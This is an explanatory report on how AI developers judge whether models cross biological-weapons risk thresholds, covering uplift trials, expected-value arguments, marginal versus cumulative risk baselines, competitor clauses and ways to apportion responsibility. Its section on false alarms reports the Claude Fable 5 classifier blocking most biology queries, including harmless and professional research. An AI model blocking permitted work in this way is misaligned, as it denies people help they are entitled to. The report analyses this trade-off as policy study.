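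Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. It based that verdict mostly on the findings of a few experts, who said that the model lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas, and that it judged poorly how far its own technical advice could be trusted. Only three experts assessed its help with chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's biological and chemical capabilities before release, though it let outsiders examine other risks.

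The November 2026 tests of Mythos 5.2 are more informative because they separate speed from quality. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams used the model to write technical reports on two scenarios, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other.

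Fifteen eight-hour days are 120 hours, so if the teams used all 16 hours, the model made them about seven and a half times as fast. By Righetti's rule of thumb, about seven times as many people would finish a project that took so much less effort. But finishing sooner does not bring an attacker much closer to success if the plan is poor. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team of experts.

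According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data. But it also cited work that was only superficially relevant, treated small variations on existing research as new ideas, and was poor at judging which technical details mattered. A world-leading specialist is valuable largely for that kind of judgement. The model could save a team many hours of a specialist's work without replacing the specialist, which supports the verdict that it had not reached CB-2.

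The teams also had practical problems with the software around the model, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model itself. Better software might therefore improve the results without a new model release. A launch-day assessment applies to the model as people could use it then, so the model could cross a capability threshold unnoticed a few months later.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, but doubts that this method will give warning of the model that does. Each new model does moderately better than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the difference is enough. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and that people will notice that a step change has already happened. He wants Anthropic to explain what result would have counted as crossing the threshold.

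Feasibility scores could give the kind of early warning that step counts gave in the simulated network attacks if Anthropic used the same scenarios and graders each time and stated in advance which score would count as crossing the threshold. The estimated time rose by almost 80% between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but without a stated threshold, readers cannot know whether another rise of that size would matter.

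Other evidence from the same weeks does not suggest a hidden jump. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes evaluations for Critical biological capability, a level that OpenAI's published tests had not covered by mid-2026. Mowshowitz calls GPT-6.2 Astra's progress on these evaluations small and doubts, without much confidence, that the model is at Critical. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biology. These tests mainly measure what a model can do by itself, so they could miss a change in what people can do with it.

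Whether a company judges that a model has crossed CB-2 may affect safeguards less than it seems to. According to the AI news site gentic.news, Anthropic judged the earlier Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but introduced protections for both thresholds anyway. This is another form of precaution, and one reason some people favour intermediate warning levels over a single threshold.

### The search for a common number

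If every company used the same numerical minimum, outsiders could compare and check the companies' verdicts. A shared minimum would also reduce competitive pressure, since a company with a strict threshold may lose customers to one with a loose threshold. Anterola and colleagues tried to find such a minimum for biology but could not.

Under one threshold proposed for cyberattacks, a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete an entire simulated network attack at a rate clearly above zero, with the computing budget and number of runs fixed in advance. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack even once, so a success rate clearly above zero would mark a real change. This threshold is also harder to dispute than one set at, say, 5%.

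The need for a shared minimum was already visible in cybersecurity. In April 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack three times as often as GPT-5.5, but this triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy, which has no cybersecurity threshold.

Biology has no equivalent test. A suitable one would leave room for models to improve, be accepted beyond a single company, and cover the whole process from planning to release. The *Virology Capabilities Test* meets the first two requirements but covers only part of the process. OpenAI's long planning questions leave models almost no room to improve. Anthropic's expert trials come closest to covering the whole process, but only Anthropic runs them, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

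Expert judgement could fill the gap, and biosecurity researchers have used it for years. But nobody has published estimates for biology that cover every stage separately, start from a stated baseline and have support across companies. The graders in RAND's early study, for example, scored whole plans, so the results could not show which stages AI affected. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle, at least for the lower threshold, is the lack of a measurement rather than the companies' wording, because the definitions already overlap.

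Even with that measurement, the companies would have to agree on how much harm the minimum should prevent. California's AI safety law, SB-53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. CB-2 concerns events on the scale of a pandemic. A minimum set at the companies' level would not cover attacks that the law counts as catastrophic.

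No one could yet enforce a common numerical threshold. Anterola and colleagues found no existing law or body that could hold every company to a shared framework. SB-53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a company that set its threshold higher than its rivals' would face no penalty under that law for doing so.

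## Should a small gain near an uncertain threshold be treated as a large risk?

Companies have to decide how to treat a slightly better model without knowing how close it is to a capability threshold. One approach is to treat every small gain as a small chance of a large jump in risk. Under this approach, no gain is negligible, but a gain deserves unusual concern only if there is evidence that the threshold is near.

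### The expected-value argument

The expected rise in risk from a capability gain is the chance that the gain crosses the threshold multiplied by the size of the resulting jump in risk. Suppose AI will improve in ten equal steps, and exactly one of them will raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, which are Righetti's figures without and with AI coaching. That is a jump of 0.85 percentage points. If each step is equally likely to cause the jump, each carries an expected rise of 0.085 percentage points.

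Righetti assumes that an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, so a rise of 0.085 percentage points in the annual risk of one amounts to about 2,100 expected deaths a year. Only one of the ten steps will add any risk, but nobody knows in advance which one.

If risk climbed in a straight line from 0.15% to 1.0%, each step would also add 0.085 points. Someone who expects a jump but has no idea where it is should worry about the next step as much as someone who expects a steady climb of the same total size. Expecting a jump changes the estimate for a particular step only if there is some information about where the jump is.

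### Would anyone notice a crossing?

If everyone would know at once that a step had crossed the threshold, each safe step would rule out one possible location. The chance that the next step would cross it would rise from 1/10 to 1/9, then 1/8, and so on. After nine safe steps, the tenth would be certain to cross it.

Attacks are too rare to reveal a crossing in this way. Suppose a year passes after each step. If the first step crossed the threshold, the chance of a year without an epidemic is 99%, compared with 99.85% if it didn't. A year without an epidemic therefore raises the chance that the second step is the crossing only from 10% to 10.01%. Even after nine steps and nine years without an epidemic, the chance that the tenth step is the crossing is just 10.4%.

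There may also be no threshold within the ten steps, for example because a stage that AI does not affect keeps the risk low. If the chance of a threshold is 50%, the expected rise from the first step halves. The table shows the expected rise from a step, in percentage points, given that no one has yet seen a crossing or an epidemic.

| Step | Threshold certain, crossing visible | Threshold certain, only an epidemic would reveal it | Even odds of a threshold, crossing visible |
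|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.094 | 0.085 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.053 |
| 9 | 0.425 | 0.088 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.850 | 0.088 | 0.077 |

The last column rises slowly because each safe step is also evidence that there is no threshold. After nine safe steps, the chance that the tenth crosses a threshold is only 1 in 11. So a run of safe steps is a good reason to expect a crossing soon only for someone who is sure that a threshold exists and that they would have noticed crossing it.

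If crossing the threshold would be invisible, it may already have happened. After five steps without an epidemic, there is still about an even chance that the risk is 1.0%.

Laboratory trials could reveal much more than waiting for attacks. If a trial showed that most people now failed at only one stage, and that models were improving quickly at that stage, the next step might have a one in two chance of crossing the threshold. The expected rise from that step would then be 0.425 points, five times the average. If people still failed at three unrelated stages, the chance might be one in a hundred and the expected rise 0.0085 points.

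### Chickens, T-shirts and car trips

Philosophers have long debated the same calculation for pollution, meat-eating and voting. They were writing about harms that many people cause together, so only some of their points apply to AI.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends the expected-value argument with the example of buying a factory-farmed chicken. A butcher might order a crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, so most purchases change nothing. But a customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, which is the same in expectation as causing one to suffer. Kagan imagines a light on the counter that turns from green to yellow when the next sale will trigger an order. Customers could buy freely while the light was green, but without it they have to go by the average effect of a purchase.

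Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, replies that people usually know more than Kagan assumes. He describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. The man will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000. Under Kagan's reasoning, each buyer would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts to be printed, but the actual chance is close to zero because sales never come near 18,000. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains have similar buffers and that the distance between current sales and the tipping point matters most.

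This point also applies to AI. The 1 in 10 chance in the example above reflects ignorance of where the threshold is, and anyone who knows roughly how far away it is should use a different number. But the evidence about AI is harder to interpret than a sales record. In the Active Site trial, about 95% of beginners with AI failed to finish the core tasks, which suggests the threshold is still far away. But Rodriguez and colleagues traced many failures on one task to wrong choices at a computer, which newer models might prevent.

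The worry about vanishingly small chances applies less well to leading AI models. According to the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), the philosopher Julia Nefsky divides the cases into those with an extremely small chance of making a difference, such as voting, and those with a chance of making only a very tiny difference. Leading AI models fit neither description, because a few companies release a modest number of them and each model may help millions of users at once.

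In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden defends most of Kagan's conclusion against Budolfson. He argues that buffers move thresholds further apart but don't remove them, and that knowing buffers exist gives little information about where the thresholds now are. He adds that learning more will usually lower an act's expected effect, because most acts are nowhere near a threshold. In the rare case where an act is right at one, learning more raises its expected effect. In the ten-step example, a perfect test of the first step would cut its expected rise from 0.085 points to zero nine times out of ten, and raise it to 0.85 points the other time. Most good tests should therefore be reassuring, but companies should still run them to catch the rare step that is right at a threshold.

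Hedden concedes that the argument would fail if someone deliberately kept sales away from the threshold, as the T-shirt maker might. He doubts that this happens in farming, where nobody controls world production. But governments and companies can try to do this in biosecurity. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could move the threshold further away while models improve, and the next step would then be less likely to cross it than a fixed set of ten steps implies.

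Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, argues that the expected-value approach is either too weak or too strong. It may be too weak because other drivers would push emissions past any threshold a fraction of a second later, so one car trip makes almost no difference. AI companies can argue similarly that a rival may soon release an equally capable model. But the rival's model would come months later, rather than a fraction of a second. If a model crosses the threshold three months before a rival would have, it adds about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic over those months. A one-in-ten chance of crossing would then mean roughly 530 expected deaths.

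The approach may be too strong because it treats equal contributions equally. Nefsky compares a woman who drives a large car for fun on most Sundays with one who hardly ever drives except for an occasional hiking trip to the woods. If a Sunday drive and a hiking trip produce the same emissions and the same enjoyment, then under this approach either both are wrong or neither is. This is awkward for a theory of what individuals owe one another, but less so for someone choosing safeguards, who wants to reduce risk and doesn't need to decide who has behaved badly.

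Another dispute concerns harms that nobody can perceive. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* discusses Derek Parfit's example of a thousand torturers who each turn a dial so slightly that the victim can't feel the change, yet together cause agony. Kagan insists that at least one turn must make a perceptible difference. According to Hedden, Nefsky accuses him of simply dismissing the ancient puzzle of when grains of sand become a heap. The puzzle matters little here, because the harm is an epidemic and the steps change its probability. The ten rises must add up to 0.85 points whether the curve's threshold is sharp or vague, so they can't all be zero.

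### The sceptics' reply

The expected-value argument can produce a large estimate of deaths from a guess. If there is only a 5% chance that a threshold exists within the ten steps, each step carries an expected rise of about 0.004 points, or roughly 100 deaths a year. The argument alone gives no reason to prefer 2,100 to 100.

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues examined the evidence for such guesses. They found four studies of whether chatbots help people plan attacks. One had no comparison group that used only the internet. RAND's study had 45 participants. OpenAI's had 100, half of them biologists with doctorates and half undergraduates. Neither found a statistically significant effect. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without saying whether it was statistically significant. The same contractor was involved in three of the four studies. Peppin and colleagues recommended concentrating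 on models built for biology, and on measuring how AI affects physical harm, before making policy for all general-purpose models.

The evidence was thin, but that doesn't show that the risk is small. The studies were small enough that they could easily miss a moderate effect. They also tested models from 2023 and early 2024, and if risk rises in a jump, finding no effect in those models is only weak evidence that later ones will have none.

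The companies then changed their assessments. By June 2025, when Peppin and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings, Anthropic had applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a 2026 essay, presents such reversals as a sign of how quickly the danger grew. Anthropic acted because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, although the essay states that a 2.53-fold uplift was enough to trigger the protections. The reversals are therefore better evidence of growing uncertainty than of a jump in risk.

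*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls the contribution of language models alone "debated", but describes clearer risks when people combine them with specialised biological tools. That fits the chain model, since a combination can help at several stages at once. It also suggests that both sides could underestimate how near a threshold is, because most of the evidence they cite is about chatbots alone.

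### What false alarms cost

If one in ten small capability gains crosses the threshold, a company that treats every gain as a crossing will be wrong nine times in ten. The launch of Claude Fable 5 shows how restrictive that kind of caution can be. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company blocked almost all biology queries to the model at launch. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each request, and when one detected biology, the less capable Claude Opus 5 answered instead.

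In April 2026, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether its models passed CB-1, but in August it justified the blocks by writing that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". It knew that the filter would also catch many harmless questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task and that the blocking became a running joke.

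In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about what was harmless, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Most of the benefit went to people asking about symptoms, test results and schoolwork. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, so Anthropic admits that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use Fable 5 for their research. Anthropic is working on separate access for researchers it has vetted.

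The 85% figure counts fallbacks, so it doesn't measure how many of the remaining fallbacks are unnecessary or whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests than the old one. The change probably reduced protection only slightly, since it mainly released questions that have little to do with weapons.

Under the expected-value argument, if broad blocks prevented half of the 2,100 expected deaths a year from one step, they would be worth having unless they caused more than about 1,050 deaths a year by hindering medicine. Nobody has published an estimate of how many deaths they would cause this way. The number could be large, because the virologists who still can't use the model include people who develop vaccines. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that overly broad rules could slow biomedical innovation, while weak ones could permit catastrophic misuse.

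False alarms are easier to notice than missed crossings, which favours starting with broad blocks and then narrowing them. Users complain about false alarms, and Anthropic reduced them with several weeks of work. A missed crossing might produce no sign until an attack succeeded. Anthropic also notes that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, which would have affected users in every field. These reasons justify broad blocks for a short period, but they are weaker support for blocks that keep virologists out for years.

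### Intermediate warning levels

A 2026 proposal would give companies more options by adding warning levels below and between thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2. Each level would be tied to progress on a particular bottleneck. Companies would commit in advance to measurable triggers, such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how much human correction a model's work needs.

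The proposal addresses a bias in how companies judge whether a model has crossed CB-2. A company can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to one weak stage, but showing that it has requires evidence about the whole process, which the company can't ethically test from end to end. Even worrying partial evidence therefore tends to lead to a verdict of "not crossed". With warning levels, the same evidence would count towards stronger safeguards.

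The chain model supports the idea. Suppose a person has a 0.9 chance of success at each of three stages and a 0.01 chance at each of two others. A model that raises one of the weak stages to 0.5 increases the chance of finishing from 0.007% to 0.36%, which may look unimportant. But a later model that does the same for the other weak stage would increase it to 18%. The second improvement adds 50 times as much to the chance of finishing as it would have without the first. A warning after the first improvement would be like Kagan's yellow light, since it would come while the risk was still low but the next gain had become dangerous.

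The value of a warning threshold depends on the measurement behind it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used experts' scores on two tests of laboratory troubleshooting as "threshold levels for concern". By July 2025, leading models had outscored the experts at finding errors in written protocols. Yet in the Active Site trial that summer, models of the same generation gave beginners no measurable help with the core tasks. The models had crossed a warning threshold, but difficulty finding errors in protocols was apparently not what held beginners back.

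Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on which measurement is used. Claude Mythos 5.2 saved teams far more time than Opus 5.5 had, so a trigger based on time saved might have fired, while one based on the feasibility of the teams' plans probably would not have. The example with two weak stages is a reason to rely more on feasibility, or on the number of stages at which people still fail.

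Warning levels also wouldn't stop a company from rewriting its triggers, as Anthropic did with CB-2. Their main advantage is that they let the company respond in proportion to the evidence. A low level might require only a larger trial and closer monitoring of a few topics, which would hardly affect legitimate biologists. The company could reserve blocks as broad as Fable 5's for a level at which people were failing at only one stage.

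## Against what baseline should a new model be measured?

Before a company can tie a warning level or a policy threshold to added risk, it has to choose a baseline. A new model might greatly improve an attacker's chances compared with books and search engines, but hardly improve them compared with the AI models already in use.

*Marginal risk* is the risk a new model adds relative to a chosen baseline. The baseline can be a world without modern AI (a *pre-AI baseline*) or a world that already has the models now available (a *post-AI baseline*). The 2025 paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* counts a world with the technology of 2023 as pre-AI, although people were already using chatbots by then. *Cumulative risk* is the total rise in risk from all AI models since before they existed.

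"Marginal risk" is used in two senses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses it to mean the risk that language models add compared with a world without them, which is close to cumulative risk. Anthropic uses it to mean the risk its models add beyond what other developers' models already pose. Marginal risk can be low in the second sense even when it is very high in the first.

### Ten small steps or one large one

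Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by 20% over the one before. The chance starts at 0.15%, Righetti's estimate for a world without AI coaching.

| Model | Yearly chance | Rise over the previous model | Rise over the world before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.22% | 20% | 44% |
| 4 | 0.31% | 20% | 107% |
| 7 | 0.54% | 20% | 258% |
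| 10 | 0.93% | 20% | 519% |

If each release raises the annual chance of an epidemic by a fifth over a post-AI baseline, which includes the models already available, then by the tenth release the chance is about six times the pre-AI baseline. With Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, expected deaths rise from 3,750 a year to about 23,200.

Now suppose the same total rise happens in one step. The seventh of the ten models takes the chance from 0.15% to 0.93%, and the other nine change nothing. If a company tightens its safeguards whenever a model at least doubles the risk, which models it flags depends on the baseline it chooses.

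| | Ten equal steps | One large step at model 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Post-AI baseline | None | Model 7 only |
| Pre-AI baseline | Models 4 to 10 | Models 7 to 10 |

Comparing a new model with a post-AI baseline can therefore show a jump in the help AI gives attackers, but it won't show a steady rise. After a jump, every later model that offers the same help also passes. Small increases are hard to measure too. Anthropic's expert trials were probably too small to detect a 20% difference between one model and the next, whereas a sixfold rise since 2021 would be much easier to detect.

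Whether models 8 to 10 add nothing depends on model 7's safeguards. If its filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, the yearly chance stays close to 0.15%, and a model 8 without safeguards would cause the whole jump. So a post-AI baseline should describe what people can do with existing models with their safeguards in place.

Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but recommends that companies state the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. In the ten-step example, model 1 adds 0.03 percentage points and model 10 adds 0.155, though both are 20% increases. A limit of 0.1 percentage points per release would flag models 8 to 10 even against a post-AI baseline. But a company could stay under that limit by releasing models twice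 as often in steps half the size.

According to the same paper, it is unclear for many risks whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own systems or only its competitors'. If a company counts its own, it could release all ten models itself, with no single release adding more than a fifth.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make overall risk grow exponentially, as in the ten-step example. Its strongest objection is to developers comparing a new open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) with their own previous open-weight model. Developers can't withdraw such a model once it is released, so each release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

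### What the companies compare with

Conventional risk management considers how likely and how severe a harm is, before and after protections. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers increasingly rely instead on marginal risk, which they measure against various baselines.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use. It recommends that developers name their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

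Two reports from 2025 describe what each company compares its models with. One is from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all six companies in the table. The other is *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues.

| Company | Comparison, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021; other developers' safeguards when it sets its own |
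| Anthropic | The world of 2023; other developers' safeguards when it sets its own |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with weaker security, when it sets security levels |
| Meta | Whether this particular model "uniquely" enables an attack |
| Microsoft | Tools and information now available, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools |

OpenAI and Anthropic use a pre-AI baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, and may then use a post-AI baseline to decide how much protection it needs. OpenAI tracks only harms that are "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused them in the same way with the tools of 2021. But when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. A model can therefore count as High against the 2021 baseline and still get weaker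 safeguards because of the risk that other companies' models already pose.

Meta's threshold is the clearest example of a post-AI baseline. A model reaches Meta's critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Taken literally, that definition could cover only the first model to supply the missing help. Once that model was public, an attacker could use it instead of a later equivalent, so the later model would not uniquely enable the attack. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

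Between 2023 and 2025, three companies made their policies depend more on competitors. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. It replaced this with a broader clause in October 2024. OpenAI's first framework had no such clause, but its second, in April 2025, did. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a sentence stating that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision about security.

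OpenAI kept the 2021 comparison in its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The comparison applies to the second of three tiers of help with chemical and biological weapons. The first tier covers models with little advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", a baseline with no fixed date. As public information improves, partly because of AI, more capable models could fall into the first tier.

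The *Preparedness Framework* may change too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The rewrite might not change the biological baseline, since cybersecurity prompted it.

Outsiders could easily miss a change of baseline. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' accounts did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, and they were more likely to omit a weakening than a strengthening. An AI model did the first round of coding and no second person checked Zhu's decisions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. By publishing marked-up copies of its revisions,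 Anthropic makes such comparisons easier than most developers do.

### The case for counting only what a release changes

A developer controls only its own models, so it makes sense to compare what would happen with and without a particular release. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model with no filters, blocking the same questions in another model may protect almost nobody. It would still inconvenience legitimate biologists, as the filters on Claude Fable 5 did.

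This is the reasoning behind the competitor clauses. OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the situation and meets three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
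- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Anthropic's clause, as of May 2025, applied even if the other developer was only about to pass a threshold. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Since February 2026, Anthropic has covered competitors in an appendix to its policy, and the July 2026 version keeps that appendix.

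Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are too rare to estimate total risk from, as Williams and colleagues note, but evaluators can give two models the same test. Fixed baselines go out of date because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. Someone who compared a 2026 model with the world of 2021 might credit AI with help that came from better instructional videos. Researchers also can't give a trial's control group the internet of 2021.

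The Forum also argues that a developer might be unable to keep to a fixed standard if its rivals ignored it. The careful developer could lose customers to a less careful one, which might raise total risk. The Forum concedes that marginal assessment has the opposite problem, which it calls "risk creep," where many small increases in risk, none large enough to trigger a threshold, can add up to a large one.

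### Why matching a rival can still raise risk

Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk as a general tool but object to using competitors as the baseline. A company that wants to relax its safeguards has to show that a rival's model is as capable as it seems, that the rival's safeguards really are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not add much risk.

It can be hard for a company to tell whether even its own models have passed a capability threshold. Anthropic spent most of a year unable to say with confidence whether its models had passed CB-1, and it would know far less about a competitor's. Rivals keep some of their safeguards secret, and outsiders can't necessarily identify them from a model's behaviour. These problems are smaller for open-weight models, since anyone can test those directly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to permit comparisons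 with open models when a company sets its security measures, but Williams and colleagues find its position on other safeguards less clear.

Even if the company is right about the rival, its own model could still add risk. An attacker might not know that the unprotected model exists, or might be unable to run it. If the company's better-known model loses its filters, that attacker gains help they didn't have before.

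Two models together can also help an attacker more than either would alone. The person in the earlier example has a 0.9 chance of success at each of three stages and a 0.01 chance at each of two others. An unfiltered model that raises the chance at one weak stage to 0.5 gives that person a 0.36% chance of finishing. A second company's model that raises only the other weak stage to 0.5 would give the same 0.36% by itself, but using both models would give an 18% chance.

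If the second company removed its filters because the models were equally dangerous, it would raise this person's chance fiftyfold. The company could detect this increase with a post-AI baseline if it compared the world with and without its model, but not if it compared the two models side by side. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this mistake if the company tests the models together.

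OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer provides only limited reassurance. Suppose two careful companies block 95% of dangerous requests and a third blocks 20%. If both careful companies had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to just above 20%, as long as it judged that doing so added little risk. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible developer could set the standard for the industry in this way. OpenAI's clause also does not specify when it would restore its own filters if the third company added some a month later.

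Other industries rarely use competitors' failings as a baseline. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does have a relative standard, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The nearest parallel they find is in biology. One more laboratory working with a virus that many others already study may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

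### When every developer reasons the same way

Suppose five companies each have a model that would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.93% if released without safeguards, and that once one was released, the others would add nothing. Each company thinks that each of the other four has a 44% chance of releasing its model this way, which makes the chance that at least one of them will about 90%. So each company estimates that its release would add only a tenth of the full rise, or 0.078 percentage points.

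If all five companies consider that acceptable and release their models, the risk rises by the full 0.78 points, twice the sum of their estimates. Afterwards, each company could truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, even though the five together could have prevented the entire rise by not releasing their models.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that if companies take their competitors' expected models into account, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. This can happen even if none of the five is careless or dishonest. Marginal accounting correctly describes the effect of one company's decision when the others' decisions are fixed, but here the other companies are deciding by the same reasoning.

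Anthropic now makes a second judgment that avoids this problem. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assesses both the risk its systems add beyond that from other developers' systems and the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. In the example, the industry-wide judgment would give each company 0.78 points, however many rivals were about to release models.

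The February report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones low but with substantial uncertainty. Its summary gives one rating for each threat, so the summary alone doesn't show how the two judgments differ. Anthropic has committed to publishing these reports every three to six months, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a way for the company to signal that risk across the industry has become unacceptable.

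Neither judgment measures cumulative risk. Suppose four companies have safeguards as good as Anthropic's and a fifth releases an equally capable model with none. Anthropic's own added risk would be low, because the fifth company's model is already available. The risk if everyone behaved like Anthropic would also be low, because everyone would then have good safeguards. Yet the actual yearly chance of an epidemic would be 0.93%. To capture that risk, Anthropic would need a third estimate, of the risk from all existing models as their developers actually run them. A single company would struggle to make that estimate because it can't inspect its rivals' safeguards. Williams and colleagues also worry that total risk could rise unnoticed without a regulator or other body to monitor it.

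The February report also argues that Anthropic's continued development benefits society overall, because it keeps the company in a position to do things like make safety practices workable and inform the world about AI. That may be true, but every developer can make a similar argument about itself.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If a rival releases an equivalent model three months later, the direct benefit is three months of lower risk. The pause could achieve much more if it influenced what others do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary measures alongside proposals for legislation that would also bind its competitors. A company that counted only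 the effects of its own models would leave out its influence on others.

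## Is the model that supplies the last step responsible for the whole rise?

A baseline makes it possible to measure how much risk has risen, but not to determine who is responsible. If one model turns near-certain failure into a real chance of success, blaming its developer for the whole change conflates three questions: what caused the rise, how to divide it among its causes, and who should have acted differently. A developer can cause a rise without having done anything wrong, and can also act recklessly without changing the risk if a rival had already released the same capability.

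### One rise and three contributors

In Righetti's model, AI coaching raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that adds about 21,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose the rise requires published science, an earlier AI model that helps with planning, and a new AI model that helps with the laboratory work. If any one of the three is missing, the chance stays at 0.15%.

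Under the simplest rule, the newest model is responsible for the whole rise. The chance was 0.15% the day before its release and 1.0% the day after, a rise of 0.85 percentage points.

The *but-for test* counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. All three contributors pass, and each gets credit for the full 0.85-point rise. The credits add up to 2.55 points, three times the actual rise, because the test identifies causes but does not divide the rise among them.

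The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, does divide the rise into shares. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could arrive. Three contributors can arrive in six orders, and each comes last, completing the set, in two of them. Each therefore gets a third of the rise, or about 0.28 points.

Now suppose that either model would be enough alongside the science. The table shows which contributor completes the set in each order.

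| Order of arrival | All three required | Science and either model |
|---|---|---|
| Science, earlier model, new model | New model | Earlier model |
| Science, new model, earlier model | Earlier model | New model |
| Earlier model, science, new model | New model | Science |
| New model, science, earlier model | Earlier model | Science |
| Earlier model, new model, science | Science | Science |
| New model, earlier model, science | Science | Science |

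In the right-hand column, science completes the set four times out of six and each model once. The Shapley value therefore assigns two thirds of the responsibility to science and a sixth to each model. The but-for test assigns none to either model, because removing one leaves the other in place.

| | All three required: science / earlier / new | Either model enough: science / earlier / new |
|---|---|---|
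| Last arrival | 0 / 0 / all | 0 / all / 0 |
| But-for test | all / all / all | all / 0 / 0 |
| Shapley value | ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | ⅔ / ⅙ / ⅙ |

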